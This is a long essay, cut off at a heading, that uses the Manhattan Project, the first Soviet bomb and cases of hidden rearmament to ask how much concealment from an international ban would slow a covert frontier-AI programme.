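# Wartime state secrecy and concealment from an international ban: which would a covert AI programme resemble?

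## Two kinds of secrecy: who is kept from knowing, and what

States have developed weapons in secret under two very different conditions. The Manhattan Project was the United States' wartime effort to build the first atomic bombs. The government hid the project's purpose from its enemies and most of its citizens, but it could draw on the whole national economy for money, construction and workers. Iraq in the 1980s had to hide the existence of its bomb programme, because it had joined a treaty that forbade one and had accepted inspectors on its territory.

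If governments agreed to restrict frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day), one of them might continue in secret, and the others would want to know how fast it could go. People often cite the Manhattan Project, which was huge, secret and fast, as proof that such a project is possible. But it seems an unreliable guide to what a state could do while others were searching for a forbidden programme, because no treaty forbade the Manhattan Project and no foreign inspector had a right to enter its plants. How unreliable it is depends on how much hiding slows a programme down.

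As of early December 2026, no treaty restricting frontier AI development is in force. In September, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) described catastrophic AI risk as the top agenda item for the two leaders' upcoming meeting. Two months later, the Russian newspaper Kommersant ran the headline *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026), or "Five-year cycle of AI safety talks brought no progress". Martin and Kelly (2026) were still arguing in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries, and in a sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, that outsiders could verify and audit the limits. American AI executives signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House on 29 September, but Görgen (2026) points out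 in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that it provides for no public authority that could receive reports or impose sanctions.

### Four questions to ask of a secret programme

1. From whom does the state hide the programme?
2. What does it hide: the purpose, the scale, or the fact that there is a programme?
3. Who has a right to look?
4. What happens to the state if someone finds out?

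In *wartime state secrecy*, a state hides a programme's purpose and results from enemies and the public, but no outside body has a right to check, and the programme can claim national resources at will. An enemy that discovers the programme may copy the work or try to sabotage it, but the state has broken no rule, and nobody stands ready to punish it merely for having the programme. The term also covers programmes run under these conditions outside wartime, such as the first Soviet bomb project, which did most of its work after 1945.

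In *concealment from a prohibition regime*, a state hides the existence of a forbidden programme from inspectors, suppliers and foreign intelligence services that are looking for it. The regime is the treaty ban plus any inspections, export controls and penalties that back it up, and some bans have much stronger backing than others. Outsiders have a right to inspect, though usually only in certain places. Discovery can bring penalties. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, and its Board of Governors can report a state's non-compliance to the UN Security Council (US Department of Energy, 2021). Some governments have acted without waiting for the Council, as when Israeli jets bombed a nearly finished Syrian reactor in 2007.

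A programme's *concealment penalty* is the extra time and cost, or the loss of scale, that it bears because it must avoid detection. One could try to estimate this penalty from the history of nuclear programmes. In MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, the political scientist Vipin Narang complains that analysts picture every would-be nuclear power as running a "stylized Manhattan Project", when only the United States and the Soviet Union ever had one. His book *Seeking the Bomb* separates "sprinters", the big countries that could build a bomb without fear of interference, from "hiders", which had to avoid discovery. All six sprinters got the bomb. Of the ten states that tried in secret, only South Africa succeeded, according to Switzer's review, *Seeking The Bomb* (2024).

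That striking gap is not a clean measure of how much hiding hinders a programme. Another reviewer, Shaw (2022), explains in *Seeking the Bomb* that the sprinters were states too large or too advanced for anyone to stop by military or economic means. They had less need to hide, but they also had more money, industry and scientists, so a simple count of successes combines the effects of both advantages. Switzer also considers Narang's scheme a heuristic rather than a testable model, because Narang starts with states that have already decided to seek a bomb in response to a threat and then asks whether they face one.

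The four questions also have mixed answers in some cases. Narang counts India as a sprinter, and India never joined the treaty that bans new nuclear powers. But it ran a deception effort for years, according to RAND's *Deception in Covert Nuclear Weapons Development* (2016), and American officials first learned of its May 1998 nuclear test from CNN.

### Mobilizing openly with a hidden purpose

The Manhattan Project mobilized openly, in the sense that outsiders could see the buying, hiring and building, though few people knew what it was all for. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, which adapts a Department of Energy history by Gosling (1999), compares the organisation to any other large construction company in that it bought sites, let contracts, placed orders and put up housing. Recruiters advertised in local newspapers, as the K-25 History Center's *Life in Happy Valley* recounts,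 and most of the people they hired knew little about the mission. The governor of Tennessee received official notice in July 1943 that the federal government had taken nearly 60,000 acres of the state. Even then, nobody told the governor why, writes Ray Smith, a historian of one of the plants there.

A state can keep a programme's purpose secret with guards, cover stories and a rule that workers learn only what their own job requires. Those measures have drawbacks, but they don't obviously limit the programme's size. Hiding a programme's existence limits its size more, because a very large site invites questions whatever the workers know. The Manhattan Project could even benefit from its secrecy, which Atomic Archive calls "a blessing in disguise" because managers could make decisions with little regard for normal peacetime politics.

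The wartime atomic bomb project could also survive leaks. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) reports that the official history counts more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorized people. Most of them seem to have been careless talk. A careless remark in Tennessee might have helped a German spy, but it could not have led to an international inspection, which would have been the main worry for a state in Iraq's position.

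### What a bomb programme needs

The scarce ingredient is *fissile material*, uranium or plutonium in a form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Almost none of it occurs naturally in a form that is ready to use. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the useful kind, uranium-235. It is chemically the same as the rest, so an enrichment plant has to separate it by a tiny difference in weight, repeating the process many times. Plutonium is produced in nuclear reactors, and a reprocessing plant then has to extract it from intensely radioactive spent fuel. Both routes require large, unusual factories with a reliable power supply, and chemists, metallurgists and engineers to run them.

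*The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) breaks down the project's spending by site, using the same figures as Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. Some 80% went on plants for making fissile material, and 4% on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. Wellerstein also draws a lesson from wartime Germany, where physicists were not hopelessly behind in their understanding, but the country never came close to turning that understanding into an industrial programme.

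The basic physics of the bomb was widely known even before Hiroshima, so a state that wants to hide a bomb programme has to hide factories and purchases more than ideas. For the same reason, governments that wanted to stop the spread of the bomb built their controls around the material and the machinery.

### The nuclear prohibition regime and what it can detect

The ban comes from the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which members without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them. The promise does not bind the five countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states and which kept their arsenals. A member may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. A state that withdraws and then builds weapons as fast as it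 can has chosen *breakout* over concealment. The treaty has no inspectorate of its own, but it requires members without nuclear weapons to accept checks by the IAEA.

Those checks are *safeguards*, the accounting and inspections the agency uses to verify that declared nuclear material is not going into weapons. Inspectors compare a plant's records with the state's reports, count material, take environmental samples, and fit cameras and tamper-proof seals. These methods work well for declared material at declared places. The IAEA says routine inspections under the standard agreement extend only to "strategic points" through which nuclear material should flow. An *undeclared facility*, one that a state has not reported although the rules require it to, is much harder to detect. After Iraq's programme came to light in 1991, the agency sought wider powers to look for such places, and states accept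 these powers in a separate agreement called the Additional Protocol. Coverage is still patchy. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* lists 137 states with both agreements in force. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use in 75 of them. For another 61, it reached that conclusion only about the declared material.

*Export controls* are national rules that require a licence to sell sensitive goods abroad. Forty-eight governments coordinate their nuclear export controls through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which grew out of meetings that began in 1975, after India had made its first nuclear device with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor. The members' lists cover specialised nuclear equipment and, since 1992, "dual-use" items that also have ordinary industrial uses, such as certain valves, pumps and lasers.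 Licensing officers can see what a country tries to order from abroad, including some of what it failed to get, because members tell each other about refusals so that a buyer refused by one supplier cannot simply turn to another.

Export controls miss what a country makes for itself, and may miss what it buys from a supplier that applies the rules loosely. Reitmann (2025), in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, describes some other gaps. The group is voluntary and does not check how its members apply the guidelines, and members share less information as relations between them worsen. They have also failed to agree on giving the IAEA their data on refused sales, so the people best placed to notice a suspicious pattern of orders do not routinely report it to the inspectors.

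*National technical means* are a state's own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence. The phrase dates from the 1972 arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* says it was a euphemism there for reconnaissance satellites. Michael Krepon, writing on later arms treaties, stresses that the 1972 agreements also gave those satellites legal protection. Satellites can cover a whole country without its permission. They are good at finding large construction but poor at establishing what happens inside buildings. Analysts also have to look in the right place. Narang says that Syria's reactor stood above ground, where nobody expected anyone to hide one.

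### How states organise a long deception

Brian Gordon, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, has studied how governments hide forbidden weapons work for years. In *Long-Term Deception*, Gordon (2018) describes the clearest example, which predates nuclear weapons. Germany rebuilt an air force despite the severe limits that the Versailles Treaty of 1919 had placed on its armed forces.

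The Allied control commission in Berlin made more than 800 inspections in six weeks in autumn 1924. But the Allies had let the German Defence Ministry set up a liaison group, the Army Peace Commission. The Germans were astonished to be allowed one, because they had assumed that inspectors would go wherever they wished without warning. The liaison officers obstructed the inspectors at every opportunity. People at many sites knew in advance that a visit was coming. The inspectors also lost time on rumours, including one about baby carriages that a buyer could reassemble as machine guns.

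Much of the important work was out of the commission's reach. Under secret agreements of 1922, Germany opened a flying school and test centre at Lipetsk, in the Soviet Union. It "discharged" officers while they trained there, flew in aircraft disguised as mail planes, and gave the base its own customs office so that parts could bypass the usual ports of entry. To pay for this, ministries asked the legislature for more than they needed for items such as parts and labour and diverted the excess. The Nazi government later did the same on a larger scale. Its public "white" budget reached about 340 million reichsmarks in 1936, while a secret "black" one exceeded three billion.

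Gordon sorts such measures by whether the state was revealing or concealing something, and whether that something was true. Lipetsk was a concealed fact. An example of a revealed fiction is the government's 1933 announcement that foreign bombers had dropped leaflets on Berlin, which never happened. Gordon is most interested in concealed fictions, which cover whatever a state does to protect the deception itself. These include the liaison group, the secret budgets, and a Central Bureau for German Rearmament that the regime created in 1934 to coordinate the violations. Iraq later had comparable bodies. Gordon advises analysts to search for organisations like these. A long deception needs coordination across many offices, and each office adds people who know about it.

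A hidden programme therefore needs a second bureaucracy alongside the one that builds the weapon. Gordon does not estimate how much this slowed the German air force, and a hidden budget alone does not indicate a prohibition regime, since the Manhattan Project had one too. The German case is more informative about penalties. The Allies withdrew the commission in January 1927. In its final report, the commission stated that Germany had never intended to disarm, and Britain and France did nothing. Gordon cites the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's explanation that British estimates of German air strength then stayed too low for years because higher ones would have obliged the government to act. After the inspectors left, Germany quickly built airfields in districts that foreign attachés seldom visited, although the treaty still forbade the air force that would use them.

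## The Manhattan Project: a hidden purpose and first claim on the economy

On 28 December 1942, President Roosevelt approved the construction of full-scale factories for bomb material. The report in front of him itemised about $500 million, and the final bill was more than four times that. The project exploded its first bomb in the New Mexico desert in July 1945, two and a half years after his approval.

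General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in charge, got his money through the War Department. German officials had paid for their secret air force by padding other budget lines, but Groves had the President's support and, according to the official history on Atomic Archive, knew that money would be available for as long as that support lasted. Few people in Congress knew what the money was for. The Federation of American Scientists lists "black" budgets and minimal notification of Congress among the practices that the project pioneered or refined.

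### Building several methods at once

In late 1942 nobody knew which way of making bomb material would work. Three methods enriched uranium. Centrifuges spin it as a gas, gaseous diffusion pumps the gas through porous barriers that the lighter molecules cross slightly faster, and electromagnetic separation uses a magnet to bend a beam of charged uranium atoms. The fourth method made plutonium in a "pile", the early name for a nuclear reactor.

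On 12 November the project's Military Policy Committee cancelled the centrifuges and moved everything else straight to full scale, skipping the pilot plants that engineers normally use to find faults in a new process. Groves told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building for plutonium on 1 December, the day before physicists in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction. DuPont had already warned him that mass production by 1945 was the best he could hope for, and unlikely.

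The project spent $27 million on plants to make heavy water, a possible substitute for the graphite in the reactors, but Wellerstein notes that it hardly used any during the war. The gaseous diffusion plant, K-25, was a bigger gamble. Work on its main building began in September 1943, before anyone could make a good enough barrier for it, and by the end of 1945 the plant had cost $512 million.

In spring 1944, with both uranium plants in trouble, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer told Groves that the Navy had a fourth way to enrich uranium, which used heat. Groves gave a contractor ninety days to get a plant with 2,142 separating columns running, when the Navy's own plant had 100. He then used the heat-based plant and the gaseous diffusion plant to enrich uranium part of the way, and fed their output into the electromagnetic plant. A programme with less money would probably have had to choose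 one method early, and might well have chosen badly.

### First place in the queue

Money alone was not enough to get scarce goods in a war economy. The War Production Board rationed industrial capacity through priority ratings, and manufacturers had to schedule orders by them. The Army's internal history, Manhattan District (1947), has a volume on how the project used this system.

In July 1942 the project got an AA-3 priority rating, the same as other war construction. The rating was partly a disguise, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff were keeping the higher ratings for programmes such as landing craft and aircraft, and an unexplained construction job among them would have attracted attention. But AA-3 was often too low to get anything quickly. When the project wanted $5 million of equipment from General Electric in early 1943, 80% of the company's orders already had an AA-1 rating.

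From 26 September 1942, Groves could get round this by putting AAA, the highest rating, on any item he could not otherwise get in time. The Board wanted a detailed justification for each use, but that would have revealed too much about the project, so it agreed to let the project's own liaison officer in Washington approve each use and report it within a day. No other programme had such an arrangement. The officer's AAA certificates eventually covered more than $77 million of goods. In the five months from October 1944, the project accounted for 41% of the value of all AAA orders, more than the Navy or the rest of the Army.

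The Board could also issue a directive, which told a particular manufacturer what to make first. The Manhattan District describes the project as the greatest single beneficiary of these orders in the war effort. Steel mills and foundries received about 1,200 of them for the project. In August 1944 one directive moved some 300 machinists between two Allis-Chalmers factories because the blowers for K-25 were late. Another, which the project never had to use, required the Bonneville Power Administration to supply the plutonium site before all other customers in an emergency, regardless of its contracts.

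Officers sought out the smaller items in person. In early 1944 Los Alamos, the bomb design laboratory, needed seventy machine tools, and manufacturers were quoting delivery times of four to six months. When the liaison office heard that an aircraft factory on Long Island was losing its contracts, it stationed an officer there to stop other agencies from removing the tools. It had Army trucks ready and got all seventy.

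### Silver, companies and land

The electromagnetic plant needed huge magnets, and using copper for their coils would have diverted it from shell production, so the Army asked the Treasury for silver instead. According to Y-12 National Security Complex (2011), a Treasury spokesman responded to the request for hundreds of tons by saying that the department measured its silver in ounces. The first estimate was about 6,000 tons, but the final loan was about 14,700. Reed's *Bullion to B-fields* dates the melting and casting of the bars to between October 1942 and September 1944.

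The Army's history values the silver at about $250 million, while Y-12 National Security Complex's *Our Hidden Past* gives $600 million, perhaps because it uses a different price per ounce. Whenever workers joined the silver conductors, a guard stood by to collect the filings. The last bars were returned in 1970, and Inside Science reports that about 0.04% of the metal was missing.

Groves hired large companies that already had engineers, buyers and managers. Stone & Webster of Boston built the electromagnetic plant, Tennessee Eastman ran it, and Westinghouse, Allis-Chalmers and General Electric supplied much of the equipment. DuPont, still sensitive to accusations that it had profiteered in the First World War, took on the plutonium work for its costs plus a fee of one dollar.

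The Army also needed land far from cities, for secrecy and in case of accidents. Its three main sites covered 613,000 acres, according to the Nuclear Museum. Most of this was at Hanford in Washington State, where the plutonium reactors needed the Columbia River's water and hydroelectric power. At Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee, the Army removed the farming families in late 1942 and built a town planned for 13,000 people. By 1945 it had a population of over 75,000, according to the National Park Service's *Stories of Oak Ridge*. The construction camp at Hanford housed 50,000 people at its peak, according to the Department of Energy.

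### The calutron plant

The electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, code-named Y-12, separated uranium isotopes by a method that Iraq later used. Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at the University of California designed its separators, called *calutrons* after the university. A calutron is a vacuum tank in a strong magnetic field. A source at one end sends out a beam of charged uranium atoms, and the field bends the beam into a curve. Atoms of uranium-235 are slightly lighter than those of uranium-238, so they follow a slightly tighter curve and land in a separate collector.

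Each tank collected very little, so Oak Ridge needed many of them. Bill Wilcox, who worked there during the war, gives the total as 1,152 in the Nuclear Museum's *The Y-12 Plant*. The builders arranged the tanks in large groups called racetracks, with 96 tanks in each of the first racetracks. The "Alpha" racetracks enriched uranium to only about 15%, and smaller "Beta" racetracks enriched that product to weapons grade.

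The Army's volume on the construction work, Manhattan District (1947), describes more than 200 buildings built for over $300 million. Stone & Webster's recruiters interviewed some 400,000 people, roughly the population of Houston at the time. More than 120 railway carloads of electrical equipment arrived in one two-week period. The dates in the table come from this volume, the history on Atomic Archive, Y-12 National Security Complex's *Operations start and shipments begin* and, for the 1945 output, *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program*.

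| Date | Progress at Y-12 |
|---|---|
| 18 February 1943 | Stone & Webster breaks ground for the Alpha plant |
| 1 November 1943 | The first racetrack is ready for trial runs |
| 15 December 1943 | Groves shuts it down because of faulty magnet coils |
| 27 January 1944 | Official start of operations |
| End of February 1944 | Total output is about 200 grams, enriched to 12% |
| 11 March 1944 | The first Beta building opens |
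| April 1944 | Four Alpha racetracks run together for the first time, four months late |
| 10 September 1944 | The first racetrack in the second Beta building is ready |
| January to June 1945 | Output averages about 6 kg of weapons-grade uranium a month |

The delays of the first winter came from equipment faults and had little to do with secrecy. Rust and sediment in the cooling oil shorted the coils, which had to go back to the manufacturer. Tanks leaked, and the magnets pulled some of them out of line. The official history attributes these problems to the lack of a pilot plant.

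Groves could respond to bad news by building more. Los Alamos warned in July 1943 that a bomb would need three times as much material as previously estimated, and by the autumn he had agreed to more than double the size of Y-12. Even so, material was short until the end. *The atomic bomb* (2026) puts the stock of enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb at about 64 kg, too little to allow a test beforehand. Six months of production at 6 kg a month yields only 36 kg, so the rest must have come from earlier runs, from July, or from less highly enriched material.

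### How big the project was

Most accounts put the cost at about $2 billion, and the official history says that Groves and his staff had spent about $2.2 billion by the end of the war. That figure seems slightly off. Monthly accounts from another official history total about $1.7 billion by the end of July 1945 and reach $2.19 billion only in December 1946. A reader named Stan Norris copied out these accounts in a comment under *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). Monthly spending peaked at $111 million in August 1944. Even with the later costs included, the project took less than 1% of US spending on the war.

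The usual figure for the workforce is about 125,000, though AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, an article on proposals for an AI "Manhattan Project", gives nearly 129,000. Wellerstein traces the lower figure to an Army personnel report that counted 125,310 people at work in June 1944. He points out that this was only the peak, and that the project hired about 610,000 people by the end of 1946. He estimates that some 485,000 of them joined in time to help make the wartime bombs. These are counts of hirings, so anyone who left and came back may appear twice. Turnover among construction workers averaged 20% a month at Hanford and 17% at Oak Ridge. Thousands of workers left every month, which the project could tolerate because most of them did not know what they had been building.

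The most misleading popular figure is for electricity. The official history repeats a claim that Oak Ridge used one-seventh of all the power produced in the country. Reed, in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, checked this against the records and found that use peaked at about 200 million kilowatt-hours in August 1945. That was 0.9% of national generation, which is still an extraordinary amount for one site. The one-seventh claim goes back to the memoirs of Kenneth Nichols, the Army's district engineer. Reed suspects Nichols was thinking of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional supplier, since Oak Ridge's full supply would have taken about an eighth of the Authority's capacity.

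### What secrecy cost

According to the Manhattan District, managers at Y-12 divided the work so finely that very few people knew its overall scope. The academic scientists found the rules a constant irritant. Background checks turned away many applicants at both Oak Ridge and Hanford, Wellerstein says, and some tasks at Y-12 were open only to workers with special clearances, when skilled people were already scarce. At Los Alamos, the authorities monitored all communication with the outside world, and some families travelled there under code names. The name "Manhattan" was also a useful cover. The Army named the district after its first headquarters, on Broadway, and kept the name after the real work had moved to Tennessee.

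All this took a security organisation. DVIDS's *CIC Detachment Activates for Manhattan Project (18 DEC 1943)* says it grew from a small protective section in 1942 to a dedicated detachment of the Army's Counter Intelligence Corps. Its agents went undercover as gamblers, exterminators and electricians, and one worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years. They tried to trace every leak to its source. When Protestant ministers in the South began preaching in 1943 about the devastating energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235, investigators followed the idea to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the larger security effort included the 1,500 or so leak cases and corrective action over more than 1,200 breaches of the rules for classified material. An employee who broke the rules usually got a reprimand and a warning about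 the Espionage Act.

Secrecy also made it harder to buy supplies. By spring 1944 the Thordarson Electric Company in Chicago had more than 100 of the project's AAA orders for electrical parts. Each contractor insisted that its own job was the most important to the war, and the government division that supervised the company had never heard of any of them. The project had to take over the scheduling of almost the whole factory for about a year. During a gas shortage in the winter of 1944–45, officials found that several of the project's essential suppliers ranked too low to be protected, because nobody had told the gas allocators whom these companies supplied. When the government halted non-essential rail traffic in the eastern states that same winter, a blanket exemption would have revealed too much, so staff had to report every affected railway car individually.

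These were nuisances more than serious delays. The Manhattan District recorded no hold-up from the rail embargo, because the Army's Transportation Corps told the railways to move the project's cars as soon as the district certified them. Roosevelt's decision to exclude the Navy from the bomb project may have delayed it more, since Groves was not up to date on the Navy's enrichment work until Oppenheimer wrote to him in April 1944. But Groves's scientific superiors had known of that work since 1942 and had judged it too slow, so secrecy was only part of the reason for the late start. The longest delays in 1944 came from coils, barriers and poorly focused beams, and would have happened in an open project too.

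### Who was kept in the dark

Secrecy worked well against the American public. The wartime Office of Censorship asked editors in 1943 to keep atomic research out of print, and many of the project's workers learned what they had been making from radio reports of Hiroshima. The ministers' sermons suggest that the basic idea was still in circulation, but the public had no reason to connect it with the new towns in Tennessee and Washington.

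The secrecy's effect on Germany and Japan is harder to judge. Neither country stopped the project, and the Japanese government did not know the atomic attacks were coming in August 1945. But Germany never had an industrial bomb programme, and Japan could not give its own research a high priority as shortages worsened, so a detailed leak might not have helped either country much. The official history mentions about 100 suspected espionage cases and 200 suspected sabotage cases. The New York Times' *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says* (2014) called the espionage cases "confirmed", which is stronger than the original wording.

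Secrecy failed against the Soviet Union. Several Soviet agents and sympathisers penetrated the project, and their reports helped the Soviet Union build its first bomb. The Army's security historians wrote that they had detected espionage attempts, but believed, wrongly, that prompt action had prevented the loss of any substantial amount of information. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) dates that passage to 1944, but it may be later. Groves commissioned the history only in late 1944, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post, and The New York Times dates the security report to December 1945.

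The New York Times article describes a "huge blind spot" about an ally determined to steal the bomb's secrets. But the United States lost only information to the spying, and construction at Oak Ridge continued as before.

### What an inspector would have seen in 1944

Suppose a treaty had forbidden all this, and a foreign inspector who understood nuclear fission had arrived at Oak Ridge in the summer of 1944 with the right to enter. The first odd thing would have been a town on what had been farmland two years earlier. K-25 was a U-shaped complex of 50 four-storey buildings, half a mile long, beside what became the world's largest steam-driven power station. Y-12 had an eight-foot fence, guard towers and rows of giant magnets wound with silver.

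The supplies would have been just as hard to explain. More than 55,000 carloads of materials and equipment went to Tennessee during the project, and the uranium that came out for the first bomb weighed about as much as one person. No ordinary factory ships so little relative to what it receives. An inspector with modern methods could also have wiped a surface in Y-12 and tested the dust for enriched uranium. Groves could have refused entry to particular buildings, but under a ban, a refusal at a site this large would have been close to an admission.

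Hanford would have been no easier to disguise. Its planners had asked for about 225 square miles, with the reactors and chemical plants at least a mile apart and nothing within four miles of the chemical plants, because they feared radioactive accidents. An inspector might have guessed the site's purpose from a map. Hanford was ready to begin operating that summer, with a guaranteed supply of electricity from the Columbia River dams. The project's workforce peaked in June 1944, thirteen months before the first bomb test, so other governments would have had more than a year to object, impose penalties or attack.

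## The first Soviet bomb: total mobilization in peacetime, with no treaty to break

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, just over four years after Hiroshima. It did most of the work in peacetime, in a country that the German invasion had wrecked. The state hid the project as thoroughly as it could, but no treaty forbade it and no foreign inspector had a right to look for it. The project is therefore a fairly good test of whether extreme secrecy alone slows a programme down.

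### Good information and few resources, 1942–1945

In September 1942, with German troops deep inside the country, the Soviet government told the Academy of Sciences to resume its research on nuclear fission. The State Committee of Defence's decree *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* (1942) called for a report by the following April on whether a uranium bomb was possible. In February 1943 the government set up a small institute, Laboratory No. 2, under the physicist Igor Kurchatov.

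Kurchatov was soon well informed about the American work. In July 1943 he wrote that he had studied 237 intelligence reports on it, including 29 on gaseous diffusion and 29 on graphite reactors (Shamberg, *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, 2001).

He lacked uranium. According to Medvedev's *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*, he wanted 50 tonnes for an experimental reactor and 150 for a production reactor, and he had 700 grams of powder left over from before the war. Donkeys carried the ore down mountain paths in Central Asia, at most 100 kg at a time. At the end of 1944, when the American plants were already producing bomb material, about 500 people worked in the entire Soviet uranium industry.

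### Wartime priority without a war

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed an edict that made this small effort the country's first priority. The edict (Soviet State Defense Committee, 1945) created a Special Committee to direct all the work and a First Chief Directorate to run the laboratories, mines and factories. Lavrentiy Beria, who controlled the secret police and the prison camps, chaired the Special Committee.

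The committee had its own account at the State Bank and line in the national budget, and could issue orders that other ministries had to obey. Groves had to negotiate with the War Production Board for his priority ratings, whereas Beria's committee included the head of the state planning agency, Nikolai Voznesensky. The edict required Voznesensky to set up a department in the agency solely to serve the project. Outsiders needed special permission even to ask the Directorate for information.

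The committee drew in twenty more research institutions that September. Its members could order any official to work for the project and, Shamberg writes, they accepted no excuses. When a new enrichment plant in the Urals kept breaking down, Beria gave its managers three months to fix it and told them to "prepare rusks", meaning dried bread for prison. He also called in outside chemists, and the plant got new motors and a workshop to supply dry air.

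Beria's way of managing the project had drawbacks. In November 1945 the physicist Peter Kapitsa complained to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who waved the baton but could not read the score. Kapitsa was off the committee within a month, and in 1946 he lost his institute.

The secrecy went further than in the United States. In April 1946 the government chose Sarov, a small monastery town about 400 km from Moscow, for the bureau that would design the bomb. It fenced off 215 square kilometres and removed the town from maps. For some forty years, residents could not mention the town's old name. Official papers called the bomb a "rocket engine" and plutonium "heavy fuel". From March 1946 Boris Vannikov, the head of the First Chief Directorate, was also Minister of Machine-Building for Agriculture. That ministry had inherited munitions factories that the project could use.

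### The workforce

Prisoners did much of the building and mining. Medvedev gives figures for several of the main sites, including Chelyabinsk-40, the closed city in the Urals where the project made its plutonium.

| Site or group | Number of people | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines and mills in Central Asia | 18,000, including 7,210 prisoners | 1950 |
| Chelyabinsk-40 | 45,000 builders, mostly prisoners and soldiers | 1948 |
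| Sarov | More than 10,000 prisoners | End of 1947 |
| Enrichment plant in the Urals | 10,000 prisoners | August 1949 |
| Uranium mines in Central Europe | Nearly 50,000 German prisoners of war | 1948 |

These numbers add up to about 133,000, slightly more than the Manhattan Project's peak, but they come from different years, so the sum is only a rough guide. The true total was probably higher, because the table leaves out civilian miners in Germany and Czechoslovakia and the hundreds of institutes and factories that supplied the project. The figures for single sites are also uncertain. Shamberg puts the number of prisoners building the enrichment plant at 7,000. The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb* quotes a CIA document that puts about 60,000 convicts and 25,000 soldiers at Chelyabinsk-40, nearly twice Medvedev's number, although part of that count is dated 1956.

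Using prisoners created a security problem because they might talk once they finished their sentences, so the government kept them. It made some stay on as "free" workers, and in December 1948 it ordered 2,000 people who had finished their work at Sarov to be sent to a camp in Magadan, in the far east of the country. Because of the secrecy, villagers downstream of Chelyabinsk-40 also kept drinking from a river full of radioactive waste, and resettlement began only in 1955. All this did terrible harm to people who had no power to refuse, but it did little to slow the bomb.

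### Uranium and the attempt to deny it

The United States and Britain did try to slow the Soviet project. Through their joint Combined Development Trust, they bought control of the best uranium deposits they could reach, including those in the Belgian Congo. According to CIA historian Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, the Americans had access to ore that was more than half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1–2%. Much of the Central Asian ore was poorer still. In 1949 the mines there dug up 407,500 tons of it to get about 200 tons of uranium.

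Western governments also restricted exports of equipment for uranium production. Steury dates these controls to April 1946 and attributes them to CoCom, the committee through which Western countries coordinated restrictions on trade with the Soviet bloc. That date looks too early, because CoCom did not exist until 1949. But American analysts were certainly counting on restrictions of this kind by March 1948, when they judged that Soviet atomic plants were short of laboratory equipment.

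The Soviet Union overcame its uranium shortage largely because its army occupied half of Europe. In 1945 a search team found some 100 tons of uranium compounds in Germany, enough to supply Kurchatov's experimental reactor. By Shamberg's figures, new mines in East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Poland then delivered 209 tons of uranium in 1947 and 979 tons in 1949, while Central Asia supplied 66 and 200 tons. Medvedev takes the 66 tons to be concentrate containing only about 25 tons of metal. If so, the project depended even more on Central Europe.

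About 300 German specialists had also come by the end of 1948. They worked mainly on uranium, not on the bomb design. One of them, Nikolaus Riehl, received the Soviet Union's highest civilian decoration for his work producing pure uranium metal. Pavel Oleynikov, a Russian nuclear specialist quoted in The Moscow Times (2019), thinks that the Soviet Union could have built the bomb without the Germans but that they certainly sped up the work.

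Even so, the shortage nearly caused a serious delay. In January 1949 the production reactor at Chelyabinsk-40 had to shut down after five months because the aluminium tubes that held its fuel were corroding. The safe repair was to drop the fuel into the water basin below and load fresh uranium, but there was not enough of it. So Beria, Kurchatov and two other project leaders decided to save the fuel. Over 39 days, workers, including thousands of prisoners, pulled out about 39,000 radioactive uranium blocks and sorted them by hand. Kurchatov joined in and received a dangerous dose of radiation. The reactor was running again by the end of March.

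Because of the denial policy, building the Soviet bomb took more labour and more lives, and probably somewhat more time. But the policy worked only where the United States and Britain could control the sellers. It gave nobody the right to enter a Soviet mine or demand an explanation for a new city in the Urals.

### The inspectors who never came

One proposal would have created such a right. On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to a new United Nations commission on atomic energy. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage the world's uranium and all dangerous nuclear plants, license the harmless ones, and send inspectors everywhere. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its own bombs, but only after the controls were working.

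Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with states banning the bomb and destroying existing ones first. Neither side gave way. In the commission's vote on 30 December, ten members backed the American approach while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan then failed in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

When Baruch presented his plan, the Soviet government had already been running its crash programme for ten months. If it had accepted, it would have had to either stop the programme or hide Chelyabinsk-40 from inspectors while more than 20,000 prisoners were building it. By refusing, it kept the right to build at full scale. It still had to keep foreigners away, but a closed country could do that fairly easily in the 1940s, before satellites. By March 1948 the CIA's field officers were reporting that no useful scientific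 information was coming out.

### What American intelligence expected

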